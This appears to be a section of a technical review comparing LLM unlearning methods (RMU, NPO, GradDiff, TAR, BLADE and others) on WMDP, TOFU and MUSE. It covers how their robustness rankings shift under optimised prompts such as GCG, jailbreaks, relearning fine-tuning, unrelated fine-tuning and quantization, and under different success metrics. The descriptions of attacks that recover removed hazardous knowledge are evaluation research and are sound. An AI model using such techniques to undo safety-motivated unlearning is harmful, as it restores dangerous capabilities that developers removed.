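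To test whether tampering attacks add information beyond prompt attacks, Che and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predicted a model's worst result under prompt attacks, including the institute's, from its results under a few other attacks. They tested each regression on a method whose checkpoints they had left out of the fitting. With three attacks as predictors, prompt attacks alone explained 77% of the variation, and combinations that could include tampering explained 82%, a modest gain. They suggest that this gain understates the value of tampering, because the two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, correlate at 0.88, so results under one predict results under the other well. A new attack might resemble neither. Tampering did not consistently improve predictions of the average success of prompt attacks.

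The predictions carried over poorly to a different test of knowledge, the institute's own evaluation of hazardous biology. Model scores on that evaluation correlated with WMDP accuracy at 0.64. After Che and colleagues controlled for this correlation, gains in WMDP accuracy from tampering predicted little of the remaining variation in scores, with pruning and benign fine-tuning as partial exceptions.

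### A safe estimate with the wrong order

The rank correlation of −0.16 is compatible with the success of fine-tuning as a cautious estimate, because a cautious estimate has to give higher scores than prompting but doesn't have to rank the methods the same way. Under the best prompt attack, for example, GradDiff scored 27%, RR 28% and RMU 34%. Under the best tampering attack they scored 67%, 66% and 57%, which is higher for all three methods but in the opposite order.

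A cautious estimate, like a proven upper bound, settles the order of two methods only if the estimate for one is below a score already achieved against the other. In the table, tampering got 36% from TAR, while prompts got 38% from ELM and 39% from RMU+LAT. If 36% really is an upper limit on what prompts can get from TAR, then TAR is more robust against prompts than ELM and RMU+LAT, although the TAR model can barely write. For every other method, the tampering score is at least 57%, far above any score that a prompt achieved, so the cautious estimate settles only these 2 of the 28 pairs.

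Casper argues that resistance to brief fine-tuning could support a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release, even if the model's weights stay private. This use of the result is sensible because a safety case concerns one model at a time. If a developer fine-tunes the model and finds little hazardous knowledge, they need only the cautious estimate to conclude that prompts are unlikely to find more. But a developer who uses fine-tuning results to choose between two methods is relying on their order, which may be wrong for prompts.

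High correlations between attacks across checkpoints can mislead in a similar way. Early in unlearning, a model still shows most of its hazardous knowledge, so an attack has little to recover. Later there is more to recover and most attacks gain more, so the gains from any two attacks will tend to correlate for that reason alone. In this invented example, three methods have three checkpoints each, and each cell gives the gain in points under a prompt attack and then under fine-tuning.

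| Method | Early checkpoint | Middle checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 and 2 | 5 and 18 | 10 and 40 |
| Y | 0 and 2 | 6 and 17 | 12 and 37 |
| Z | 0 and 2 | 7 and 16 | 14 and 34 |

Over all nine checkpoints, the gains from fine-tuning and from the prompt attack have a correlation of 0.95, which reflects how far unlearning had gone. The choice between methods depends on the comparison within a column. Among the late checkpoints, which are the ones a developer would release, the two attacks rank the methods in opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −1. X is the most robust against the prompt and the least robust against fine-tuning, and Z is the reverse.

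The published summary doesn't show how much of the correlation in the real data arises this way. Testing each regression on a method left out of its fitting offers some protection, but most of the accuracy could still come from distinguishing early checkpoints from late ones. Che and colleagues have released the results for all 64 checkpoints they trained, so anyone could check by computing the correlation between attacks separately at each of the eight stages, with one checkpoint per method.

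## Later comparisons across attack types

Che and colleagues found almost no relation between how eight methods ranked under prompt attacks and how they ranked under tampering, but all eight started from the same base model. Later comparisons cover more methods and other base models, and they add quantization, which compresses a model and can accidentally undo unlearning. These comparisons show further ranking reversals, but they also provide the best evidence so far that part of a ranking can stay the same when the attack changes.

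### Twelve methods under the same attacks

Fan and colleagues used twelve methods to remove WMDP's hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight are not hardened against attack: the output-divergence methods GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO; the representation-change methods RMU and RR; and the trained-rejection methods ELM, DPO and IDK+AP. IDK+AP adds a term to the IDK loss that protects normal answers on the retain set. The other four are hardened: NPO with SAM, NPO with IRM, RMU with LAT, and TAR.

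They tuned the settings of each method and then ran the same attacks on all twelve.

| Attack | What it uses | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning | The forget set | 100 steps of 4 examples |
| Unrelated fine-tuning | GSM8K (school mathematics), SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) or MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 250 steps of 32 examples |
| Optimised prompt | Enhanced GCG | – |

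Relearning with 400 examples brought back more knowledge than fine-tuning on 8,000 unrelated examples. Some of this apparent recovery could be new learning, because the forget set covers the subject of the test and there were no held-out facts to check against.

Among the unhardened methods, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted relearning better than RMU, RR, ELM and DPO. The order could reverse under unrelated fine-tuning, where RMU did better than NPO on multiple-choice questions. DPO resisted unrelated fine-tuning best within its family but had no consistent advantage under relearning.

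Other studies disagree about the ranking under relearning. Łucki and colleagues also found NPO ahead of RMU after fine-tuning on a few forget-set examples. But RMU did better than NPO on biology in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Che and colleagues, who used the same base model as Fan and colleagues, found that RMU did better than GradDiff under tampering. The studies tuned their methods differently and attacked them with different text for different lengths of time, and any of these differences could determine the ranking.

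### NPO and RMU on a larger model

Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B to check that the pattern was not specific to one model. The table shows percent accuracy on the WMDP questions.

| Attack | NPO | RMU | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 32 | – |
| Relearning | 69 | 79 | NPO |
| Fine-tuning on GSM8K | 60 | 32 | RMU |
| Fine-tuning on MNLI | 70 | 35 | RMU |
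| Fine-tuning on SST-2 | 53 | 36 | RMU |
| Quantization | 36 | 29 | RMU |

Fine-tuning on school mathematics recovered 24 points from the model unlearned with NPO and none from the model unlearned with RMU. Fine-tuning on MNLI recovered as much from the NPO model as fine-tuning on the forget set did. Since MNLI contains no hazardous biology, NPO must have left most of that knowledge in the weights.

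Fine-tuning may also have repaired general damage. Before the attacks, the NPO model solved none of the GSM8K problems, while the RMU model solved 90%. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the NPO model scored 14% and the RMU model 45%. But the NPO model scored 72% on MMLU, only 4 points below the RMU model, so it could still answer multiple-choice questions. General repair therefore probably explains little of its gain on the WMDP questions, which are also multiple-choice.

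RMU leads under four of the five attacks and has the better mean (42% against 58%), but NPO has the better worst case (70% against 79%). A provider worried about customers fine-tuning a hosted model on harmless data would choose RMU. A developer releasing the weights would have some reason to prefer NPO, though neither method protects much against an attacker who has the forget set.

RMU's resistance to unrelated fine-tuning may also depend on the particular model and settings. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, fine-tuning on GSM8K undid most of RMU's effect on Llama-3-8B. Fan and colleagues used a single learning rate and step count for all their unrelated fine-tuning. A search over settings, like the one in *TamperBench*, might have found some that let fine-tuning on mathematics problems undo RMU's effect on Qwen as well.

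### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. The software rounds each weight to the nearest of 256 values with 8 bits, or of 16 values with 4 bits. People who run open models on their own computers routinely quantize them without intending to recover forgotten knowledge.

Rounding can undo unlearning if unlearning moved the weights only a little. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between neighbouring permitted values and $\delta$ the distance that unlearning moved a weight. If $\delta$ is smaller than $\Delta$ and the weights lie at random between the permitted values, the share of weights that round to the same value as before unlearning is

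$$1-\frac{\delta}{\Delta}$$

Over the same range, 4-bit values are 17 times as far apart as 8-bit values. If unlearning moved every weight by twice the 8-bit spacing, every weight would round to a new value at 8 bits, but at 4 bits about 88% would round to the same value as before unlearning.

The results for NPO on MUSE's Harry Potter books fit this explanation. Fan and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it answered questions about the forgotten text and about the text it was meant to keep.

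| Method | Text | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Forgotten | 2.10 | 2.12 | 30.30 |
| NPO | Retained | 55.31 | 52.89 | 48.79 |
| RMU | Forgotten | 24.44 | 24.06 | 8.16 |
| RMU | Retained | 59.55 | 55.80 | 25.84 |

If lower scores on the forgotten text are better, NPO goes from far ahead at full precision to far behind at 4 bits. However, RMU's improvement at 4 bits mostly reflects general damage to the model. Its score fell by 67% on the forgotten text but also by 57% on the retained text, so the compressed model had become worse at answering questions about both.

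NPO's rise is also hard to interpret. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) report a score equivalent to 30.3 on forgotten knowledge for a MUSE Books reference model never trained on the forgotten text. If the two papers' measures and base models match, the quantized NPO model shows no more knowledge than a model that never read the books. Ranked by closeness to that reference, RMU would be better at full precision and NPO at 4 bits, the opposite of the earlier ranking at each precision.

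Quantization barely changed accuracy on WMDP. NPO stayed at 28% at every precision, and RMU went from 27% to 26%. RMU's MMLU score fell from 60% to 56%, while NPO's stayed at 46%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the effect of quantization depends on the benchmark and the unlearning objective. One possible reason is that unlearning on WMDP moved the weights further, but they did not test this. A robustness ranking that includes quantization therefore needs results for the kind of knowledge the developer wants to remove.

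### Prompts compared with the two kinds of fine-tuning

Under optimised prompts, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO again generally did better than the representation-change methods. ELM had almost no resistance, consistent with its weak results in Che and colleagues' comparison. IDK+AP barely changed. Fan and colleagues suspect that the output-divergence methods resist prompts partly because they have damaged the model's ability to write.

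Across the twelve methods, robustness to prompt attacks correlated more closely with robustness to relearning than with robustness to unrelated fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues attribute this to enhanced GCG and relearning both using material from the forgotten domain. If they are right, an evaluator could use relearning to predict how methods rank under prompt attacks.

That seems to conflict with the finding by Che and colleagues that fine-tuning on biology text behaved unlike the other attacks, while pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text behaved like some of the prompt attacks. The choice of prompt attack may explain part of the conflict, because those similar prompt attacks use no gradients, while enhanced GCG does. Chance could also explain some of it. With twelve methods, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.8, so only a large difference between two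 correlations would show that one attack is the better predictor.

### Do the hardened methods keep their lead?

SAM, IRM and TAR typically improved robustness to relearning, unrelated fine-tuning and prompts, including attacks they were not designed for. SAM protects against small changes to the weights, but it also helped against prompts, which don't change the weights. This is the best evidence in any of the comparisons that a ranking can hold when the attack changes. For SAM and IRM, the evidence comes from a controlled comparison of NPO with and without the addition, on the same base model and forget set.

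The evidence is stronger for some of these additions than for others. IRM was trained on GSM8K, with 48 problems per step for 125 steps, so the test that uses GSM8K for unrelated fine-tuning almost repeats its training. The fine-tuning tests on SST-2 and MNLI do not, nor do the relearning and prompt tests. SAM has some independent support from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, where adding it to another method lowered accuracy on cybersecurity and historical years after relearning but raised it slightly on biology.

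TAR's lead is the least certain. Qi and colleagues broke TAR by lengthening the warm-up, and the relearning attack here ran for only 100 steps at a single learning rate. TAR also did much worse than RMU on open-ended tests of general ability, so some of its robustness may again come from damage to the model.

Adding LAT to RMU did not consistently improve it. Fan and colleagues plotted how the forget loss changes as the weights move away from their final values, and found a smooth surface for TAR but an irregular one for RMU with LAT. They suggest that LAT protects only against small disturbances close to those it trained on. This is consistent with the results from Che and colleagues, whose attacks recovered about as much knowledge from RMU with LAT as from plain RMU.

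So only part of the ranking holds across attacks. NPO with SAM or IRM ranks above plain NPO, but the order of NPO and RMU is unsettled. Even this partial ranking can mislead if robustness is the only criterion. IDK+AP ranked above DPO in overall robustness, but came last of the twelve methods when Fan and colleagues ranked them by forgetting and utility together.

### Five methods on three models

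Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tested a smaller set of methods on more models. They tried to make Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B forget Harry Potter, Star Wars or William Shakespeare, using gradient ascent, DPO, NPO, RMU, or NPO+KL, which adds a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set. That gives 45 combinations, of which 44 have results. They ran four attacks on each:

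- Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model answers. The score is 0.5 if this makes no difference and approaches 1 if it reliably brings back the right words.
- GCG searches for a 20-token string for each of five questions, and the score is the share of questions on which it succeeds.
- Membership inference tries to tell the forgotten material from other text by the probabilities the model gives it.
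- In-context learning puts five solved questions about the subject before a new one, and the score is the change in accuracy.

The paper reports every run separately. The table below shows averages over models and subjects, and its last column counts the runs that passed the paper's own check for successful unlearning.

| Method | Steering | GCG | Membership inference | In-context learning, points | Passed |
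|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.0 | 9 of 9 |
| DPO | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.94 | +1.8 | 8 of 9 |
| RMU | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.86 | +2.5 | 5 of 8 |
| NPO | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.83 | +1.8 | 2 of 9 |
| NPO+KL | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.29 | −1.8 | 2 of 9 |

If lower is better throughout, as the paper's tables assume, the orders from most to least robust are:

- steering: gradient ascent, DPO, RMU, NPO, NPO+KL
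- GCG: gradient ascent, DPO, NPO+KL, NPO, RMU
- membership inference: NPO+KL, gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, DPO

In-context learning gives no usable order. One question out of 25 is worth 4 points, and every method's average is smaller than that.

In these data, the order of the methods depends more on the attack than on the model. The rank correlation is 0.6 between steering and GCG, 0.2 between GCG and membership inference, and −0.4 between steering and membership inference. Within a single attack, the orders on any two of the three models correlate at between 0.57 and 1. The order is the same on the two Llama models under steering and under membership inference. This doesn't hold everywhere, since Diamant and colleagues had found a correlation of only 0.1 between two models under jailbreaks.

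Part of the consistency may come from flaws common to all the runs. A run passes the check if the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones is below 0.10 on the forgotten subject and stays above 80% of its original level on retain questions. But five of the nine unmodified models were already below 0.10 on the forgotten subject. RMU passed in exactly those five cases, and it never changed the overlap by more than 0.01. By this measure it had hardly unlearned anything, so its scores are weak evidence of how robust RMU is when it works.

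NPO and NPO+KL each had more overlap with the correct answers after unlearning than before in 7 of 9 runs. Peleg and colleagues print the NPO loss with a minus sign in the exponent that is not in the original formula by Zhang and colleagues, and minimising their version makes the model more likely to produce the forget-set text. The sign could be a misprint, but the rising overlap is what one would expect if the experiments used it.

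Gradient ascent leads under steering, but its score of 0.5 reflects a tie at zero. The steered answers contained none of the right words in all nine runs, and the unsteered answers evidently did no better in eight of them. The GCG scores are also odd. The attack scored zero on all nine unmodified models, which still had all their knowledge, but 0.98 on the RMU models, which had barely changed. It may have failed on the unmodified models for a technical reason, or it may not have been run on them.

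It is also uncertain whether a high membership score indicates good or poor unlearning. The paper's appendix defines the score so that a high value means the model assigns the forgotten text a lower probability than other text, but then treats a high value as a sign of incomplete unlearning. If the definition is right, the ranking reverses, with DPO first and NPO+KL last. This would also fit the suspicion that NPO+KL taught the models the text, since NPO+KL lowered their scores from 0.83–0.99 to 0.16–0.48.

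### Predicting robustness without an attack

The main aim of Peleg and colleagues was a measure that predicts recovery from the model's activations, so that nobody has to run the attacks. They take a question about, say, Harry Potter and make an anonymous copy, in which Harry becomes Alex Ryden and Hogwarts becomes Crystal Academy. For question $q_i$ and its copy $a_i$, they subtract the activations at one layer:

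$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i)-h(a_i)$$

The wording is otherwise the same, so the difference should mainly reflect what the model associates with the real names. If it knows the subject, the differences for many questions should point in a similar direction. If it doesn't, they should scatter. To measure this, Peleg and colleagues split the questions into ten groups, find the average direction in each, and compute the mean squared distance between the ten directions:

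$$\text{scatter}=2-2\bar c$$

Here $\bar c$ is the mean cosine similarity between pairs of directions. The scatter is 0 if all ten directions are the same and 2 if they are unrelated on average. For Llama-2-7B it was 0.80 on questions about Harry Potter and 1.54 on questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, whom the model could not know. All ten models tested showed more scatter on the questions about fictitious authors.

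One weakness of this comparison is that the Harry Potter questions repeat a few names, while the TOFU questions were drawn at random from a collection about 200 authors. Replacing dozens of names would probably scatter the differences more than replacing the same few, even in a model that knew all the authors. A fairer test would compare one well-known person with one invented person.

After unlearning, the relation between spread and recovery depends on the attack. The table shows rank correlations with attack success across the roughly 44 runs. The two spread measures are entropies, which increase as the vectors occupy more directions.

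| Measure | In-context learning | GCG | Steering | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of group directions | −0.51 | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Spread of the differences | −0.22 | +0.22 | +0.48 | +0.20 |
| Spread of the plain activations | +0.05 | +0.45 | +0.27 | +0.29 |

Models with more scattered directions were harder to attack with in-context learning, which uses solved examples, while models with more widely spread vectors were easier to attack with GCG or steering. Peleg and colleagues suggest that in-context learning needs one coherent direction to revive, whereas GCG and steering can exploit any of several, but they acknowledge that they inferred this from the correlations alone. Their search over individual layers does not support the explanation well for GCG. The strongest correlations in that search are about −0.85 for a scatter measure and −0.83 for a spread measure,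 so greater dispersion goes with less GCG success, not more. Both correlations come from 11 runs, and each is the best result for GCG from a search over many layers and several measures.

Among the runs that passed the unlearning check, only the relation with in-context learning remained significant, and in-context learning had recovered almost nothing.

The correlation of −0.51 could largely reflect differences between subjects. Average scatter after unlearning varies more by subject, from 0.41 for Shakespeare to 0.60 for Star Wars, than by method, from 0.49 to 0.54 across the five. Shakespeare also had the lowest scatter before unlearning, at about 0.40, and gained the most from solved examples. The pooled correlation doesn't show whether the measure separates the methods on a single subject, which a developer who wants to remove that subject needs to know.

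### BLADE and UnlearningSoup

Papers that propose a new method now often test it with both prompts and relearning. BLADE, the method that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues propose, trains the model to be unsure of each token in the forget set, but only up to a point:

$$\ell_{\text{BLADE}}=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\ \tau\log V-H(p_t)\big)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens, $V$ is the vocabulary size and $H(p_t)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for token $t$. The entropy reaches its maximum, $\log V$, when every token is equally likely. With $\tau$ at 0.7, a token stops affecting training once its entropy reaches 70% of the maximum. Each forgetting step follows three steps of ordinary training on the retain set. The weight on the retain loss rises quickly when that loss gets too high and falls back slowly.

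The closest rival is PDU, which also adjusts the balance between forgetting and retaining during training. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Llama-3.2-1B when the methods had to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the TOFU authors.

| Method | Jailbreak, 1% | 5% | 10% | GCG, 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| PDU | 8.7 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
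| NPO | 22.5 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| RMU | 26.3 | 24.5 | 10.9 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| GradDiff | 30.0 | 18.8 | 15.4 | 16 | 28 | 8 |
| SimNPO | 50.0 | 54.7 | 52.6 | 28 | 28 | 16 |

BLADE does best overall, but NPO's 2.0% on the largest forget set contradicts the paper's statement that BLADE leads under jailbreaks for every forget set. The GCG test used 25 questions, so one answer changes a score by 4 percentage points, and BLADE and PDU are effectively level. Under reworded questions, BLADE was ahead or level on the 1-billion-parameter model, but PDU was slightly ahead on two of the three forget sets with the 3-billion-parameter model.

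Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also tested relearning. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on the forget set for one pass and measured the fall in a combined score for forgetting and utility. Averaged over both model sizes and all three forget sets, the score fell by 69% for BLADE and 61% for PDU. Given their scores before the attack, that would leave BLADE at about 0.25 and PDU at about 0.30. The experiment used one random seed, so the order of the two is uncertain, but neither method resisted relearning as well as it had resisted prompts.

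Because the attack text contained the answers to the test, the fall in the score cannot show how much knowledge BLADE had left in the weights. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that their training stops as soon as the tokens look forgotten and leaves no safety margin. BLADE also trains only LoRA weights, which Hu and colleagues had found easier to undo. The BLADE paper lists being able to switch these weights off and recover the original model as a practical benefit. Before an open release, the developer would have to merge them into the model, or an attacker could remove them.

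Much of SimNPO's poor performance in the table is probably due to tuning, since it ran with default settings. On the 3-billion-parameter model and the 10% forget set, its combined score before any attack was 0.19, compared with 0.64 for NPO. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same model and forget set but gave each method seven tuning runs. On that paper's combined measure of forgetting and retention, SimNPO beat NPO, 7.1 to 6.2.

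UnlearningSoup reduces the need for such tuning by averaging the weights of several models. One version starts with the original model and two unlearned ones and searches for the best mixture. The other averages the candidates left over from tuning, with more weight on the better ones:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}}=\sum_i w_i\theta_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{P_i}{\sum_j P_j}$$

$P_i$ is the candidate's score for forgetting and retention. The method adds candidates one at a time, best first, and drops any that make the mixture worse. Checking a mixture takes seconds, whereas one NPO training run on the 3-billion-parameter model took 31 minutes. The first version raised GradDiff from last to fourth of seven unlearning methods on that model, ahead of SimNPO, although every method's mixture came from the same kind of search.

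Yang and colleagues also attacked the mixtures with translated questions, jailbreaks and relearning. The mixtures were about as robust to translation and jailbreaks as the best individually tuned models. Under relearning, some were more robust and some less, which the researchers attribute to tuned models that had forgotten too much or too little. Two versions of a method can thus be similarly robust to prompt-based attacks but differ under relearning, and a ranking based on one tuned version of each method may change if the methods are tuned again.

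## How the measure of success changes the order

The measure of success can change how unlearning methods rank even when the attack stays the same. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to pick a letter, while other tests require an answer in words, which is what most chatbot users want. An unlearned model can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Evaluators also differ in whether they reward forgetting alone, forgetting combined with utility, or similarity to a model that never saw the data.

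### Choosing an answer and writing one

Fan and colleagues had their twelve unlearned models write answers to WMDP questions. Each prompt began with two examples of the expected format, so that models would not fail because of formatting alone. A judge model, trained to decide whether one statement follows from another, checked whether each written answer implied the correct one. The entailment score is the percentage of answers that did.

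| Method | Main judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 62 |
| ELM | 38 | 31 |
| DPO | 24 | 25 |
| RMU with LAT | 21 | 17 |
| RR | 18 | 15 |
| RMU | 16 | 12 |
| IDK+AP | 7 | 8 |
| GradDiff | 3 | 1 |
| NPO | 2 | 1 |
| SimNPO, NPO with SAM, NPO with IRM, TAR | 0 | 0 |

Some methods with the same multiple-choice accuracy, such as NPO and RMU, have very different scores in this table. The two judges rank the methods in the same order, and a third does too, apart from a tie, so the order isn't an artifact of one judge. But all three judges give a zero to both gibberish and a clear "I don't know".

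NPO's low score is partly due to its model writing gibberish. In one example, the NPO and RMU models both switched from the right letter to the same wrong one. When they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless fragment, and the RMU model wrote a sentence that didn't address the question. Fan and colleagues also looked at the logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. NPO had pushed the logits of all four letters down to similarly low values, far below those of the tokens in the gibberish. RMU had mostly changed which of the four letters scored highest.

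The order changes when the ranking includes the ability to write. Fan and colleagues ranked the methods on forgetting and on utility, each measured with both multiple-choice and written answers, and averaged the four ranks. RMU came first overall, although six of the other methods had entailment scores of 3% or less. DPO, the best of the trained-rejection methods, forgot less than most but followed instructions and solved mathematics problems about as well as the original model. Across the settings the researchers tried for RMU and SimNPO, SimNPO's maximum forgetting was higher, but RMU forgot more at any reasonable level of utility.

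On Qwen2.5-14B, the answer format alone reverses the order of NPO and RMU. RMU looks slightly better on multiple choice (32% against 36% for NPO), while NPO looks slightly better on written answers (28% against 34% for RMU). The NPO model had lost most of its ability to follow instructions, yet the gap in written answers is much smaller than on Llama, so a damaged model can evidently still reveal a good deal.

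### Testing the measures themselves

Measures based on exact wording can miss a leak. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model trained to forget which language a fictitious author in the TOFU benchmark writes in. After unlearning, the response's word overlap with the correct answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20, and the probability of that answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the response still contained the correct language, "English".

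In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested twelve measures of forgetting on models whose knowledge they had controlled. They used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and the TOFU task of forgetting 20 authors. They argue that a good measure must be faithful and robust.

To test faithfulness, they trained 30 models that had learned about the 20 authors and 30 that had not. They varied the learning rate, the length of training and the form of the text, so that a measure could not succeed by recognising a particular style. If $m$ is the measure, higher for more knowledge, then apart from ties

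$$\text{Faithfulness}=\Pr\big[m(\text{model that knows})>m(\text{model that does not})\big]$$

for one model picked at random from each group. A useless measure gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

To test robustness to relearning, they fine-tuned unlearned models on the forget set for one pass and did the same to models that had never seen it. With $\Delta m$ for the rise in the measured score,

$$R=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\Delta m_{\text{reference}}}{\Delta m_{\text{unlearned}}}\right)$$

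If the score rises by 0.2 for the reference and by 0.5 for the unlearned model, $R$ is 0.4. The unlearned model learned faster than the reference, so it probably still had some of the knowledge when its score was low.

The quantization test compresses the weights to 4 bits, which cannot teach the model anything:

$$Q=\min\left(1,\ \frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}}\right)$$

With the paper's own labels for before and after, this fraction would be upside down, so a rising score would count as better, contrary to the stated aim. Dorna and colleagues started with about 400 unlearned models and excluded any that had lost more than 20% of their utility or that the measure itself still rated as knowing the material. The table shows six of the twelve measures. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any part is low.

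| Measure | Faithfulness | Relearning | Quantization | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

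Exact memorization is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the tokens before them. The truth ratio compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a wrong one. Extraction strength measures how much of the answer a model needs as a hint before it can complete the rest word for word:

$$\text{Extraction strength}=1-\frac{k}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer and $k$ is the length of the shortest hint that lets the model finish it. If the model needs a five-token hint to finish a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75.

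The same measure, extraction strength, had already performed best in a study a year earlier. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) scored unlearned models before and after four kinds of attack and looked for the measure whose two sets of scores correlated best. A high correlation means that the order of the models stays largely the same after the attack. Extraction strength had the highest correlation under relearning and when the researchers decoded the model's intermediate activations. Word overlap had the lowest under relearning. However, the researchers pooled results from two base models, three sizes of forget set and four methods, so some of the correlation may come from differences between base models or forget sets. It could be high even if the order of the four methods changed within each setting.

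Extraction strength has weaknesses too. It misses facts that the model would express in other words, and it requires a fixed answer text, which TOFU has but a broad subject such as hazardous biology does not. The faithfulness test uses only ordinarily trained models, so a measure that separates them perfectly may still miss knowledge that an unlearning method has hidden. Only the relearning and quantization tests check for that.

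### One set of models, two rankings

Dorna and colleagues then ranked eight unlearning methods on the same TOFU task. They did not attack the models for this ranking, so it concerns forgetting and utility rather than robustness, but it shows how much the scoring rule matters. The score has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- Forgetting combines extraction strength, exact memorization, the truth ratio and the probability of a reworded answer, all reversed so that higher means more forgotten.
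- Privacy measures how closely the model matches a never-trained reference under four membership inference attacks.
- Utility combines TOFU's own utility score with a check for gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the three parts. In an appendix, Dorna and colleagues leave out the privacy part.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three parts | Without privacy |
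|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IDK | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| IDK with DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Never-trained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

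SimNPO comes first when the ranking counts all three parts together and sixth when it leaves out privacy, while GradDiff moves from last to first. The rank correlation between the two orders is about −0.6, even though the models and their answers are the same.

SimNPO ranked first because its forgetting score of 0.32 almost equals the reference's 0.31. It also kept all its utility. GradDiff made the forgotten answers so improbable that anyone comparing it with the reference could tell they had been altered. SimNPO leads RMU by only about 0.005 before rounding, so the two are effectively tied.

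Without privacy in the score, the reference model, which never saw the data, would rank below six of the eight methods. (The paper prints 0.58 for the reference in both rankings, but its forgetting and utility scores give 0.47 for the ranking without privacy.) The two-part score is flawed because it rewards a model for appearing to know less about the data than a model that never saw it. That may not bother a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge, since an abnormally low probability for a dangerous answer does no obvious harm. But GradDiff would be the worst choice for someone who wants to hide that a person's records were in the training data.

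The tuning also worked against some methods. Dorna and colleagues tried up to 27 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best forgetting and utility. They left out privacy because a real developer would have no reference model. For NPO and AltPO, this probably selected versions that had forgotten too much, which then scored worse on privacy. They say that the choice of tuning measure can change the ranking considerably and that they have not found the ideal scheme. They also acknowledge that critics call the underlying benchmarks weak measures of progress, and that a good measure may need more than faithfulness and robustness.

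SimNPO came last in another TOFU test. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used eight methods to make a three-billion-parameter model forget two authors, then had a judge model rate the answers. On the judge's combined score for forgetting and retention, NPO got 0.64, GradDiff 0.49, RMU 0.43 and SimNPO 0.22. For these four methods, the rank correlation is −0.8 with the three-part score in *OpenUnlearning* and +0.8 with the two-part score. This fits with privacy explaining the difference, but four methods are weak evidence. The model and forget set also differed, SimNPO ran with default settings, and judge models make mistakes, as the check by Gupta and colleagues showed.

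### Comparing methods at equal utility

If one method forgets more and another keeps more utility, any combined score needs an exchange rate between the two. The unlearning score of Che and colleagues, for example, subtracts one loss from the other. Wang and colleagues avoid this by bringing all methods to about the same utility first. They mix the weights of the unlearned model, $\theta$, with those of the original, $\theta_0$:

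$$\theta_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

They choose the largest $\alpha$ that keeps a set share of the original extraction strength on retained data (90% for Llama-2-7B), then compare how much of the forgotten data each mixture can still reproduce. These are the extraction strengths for four methods that had to forget ten TOFU authors.

| Method | Forgotten data, before mixing | Retained data, before mixing | Forgotten data, mixed | Retained data, mixed |
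|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.77 | 0.83 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

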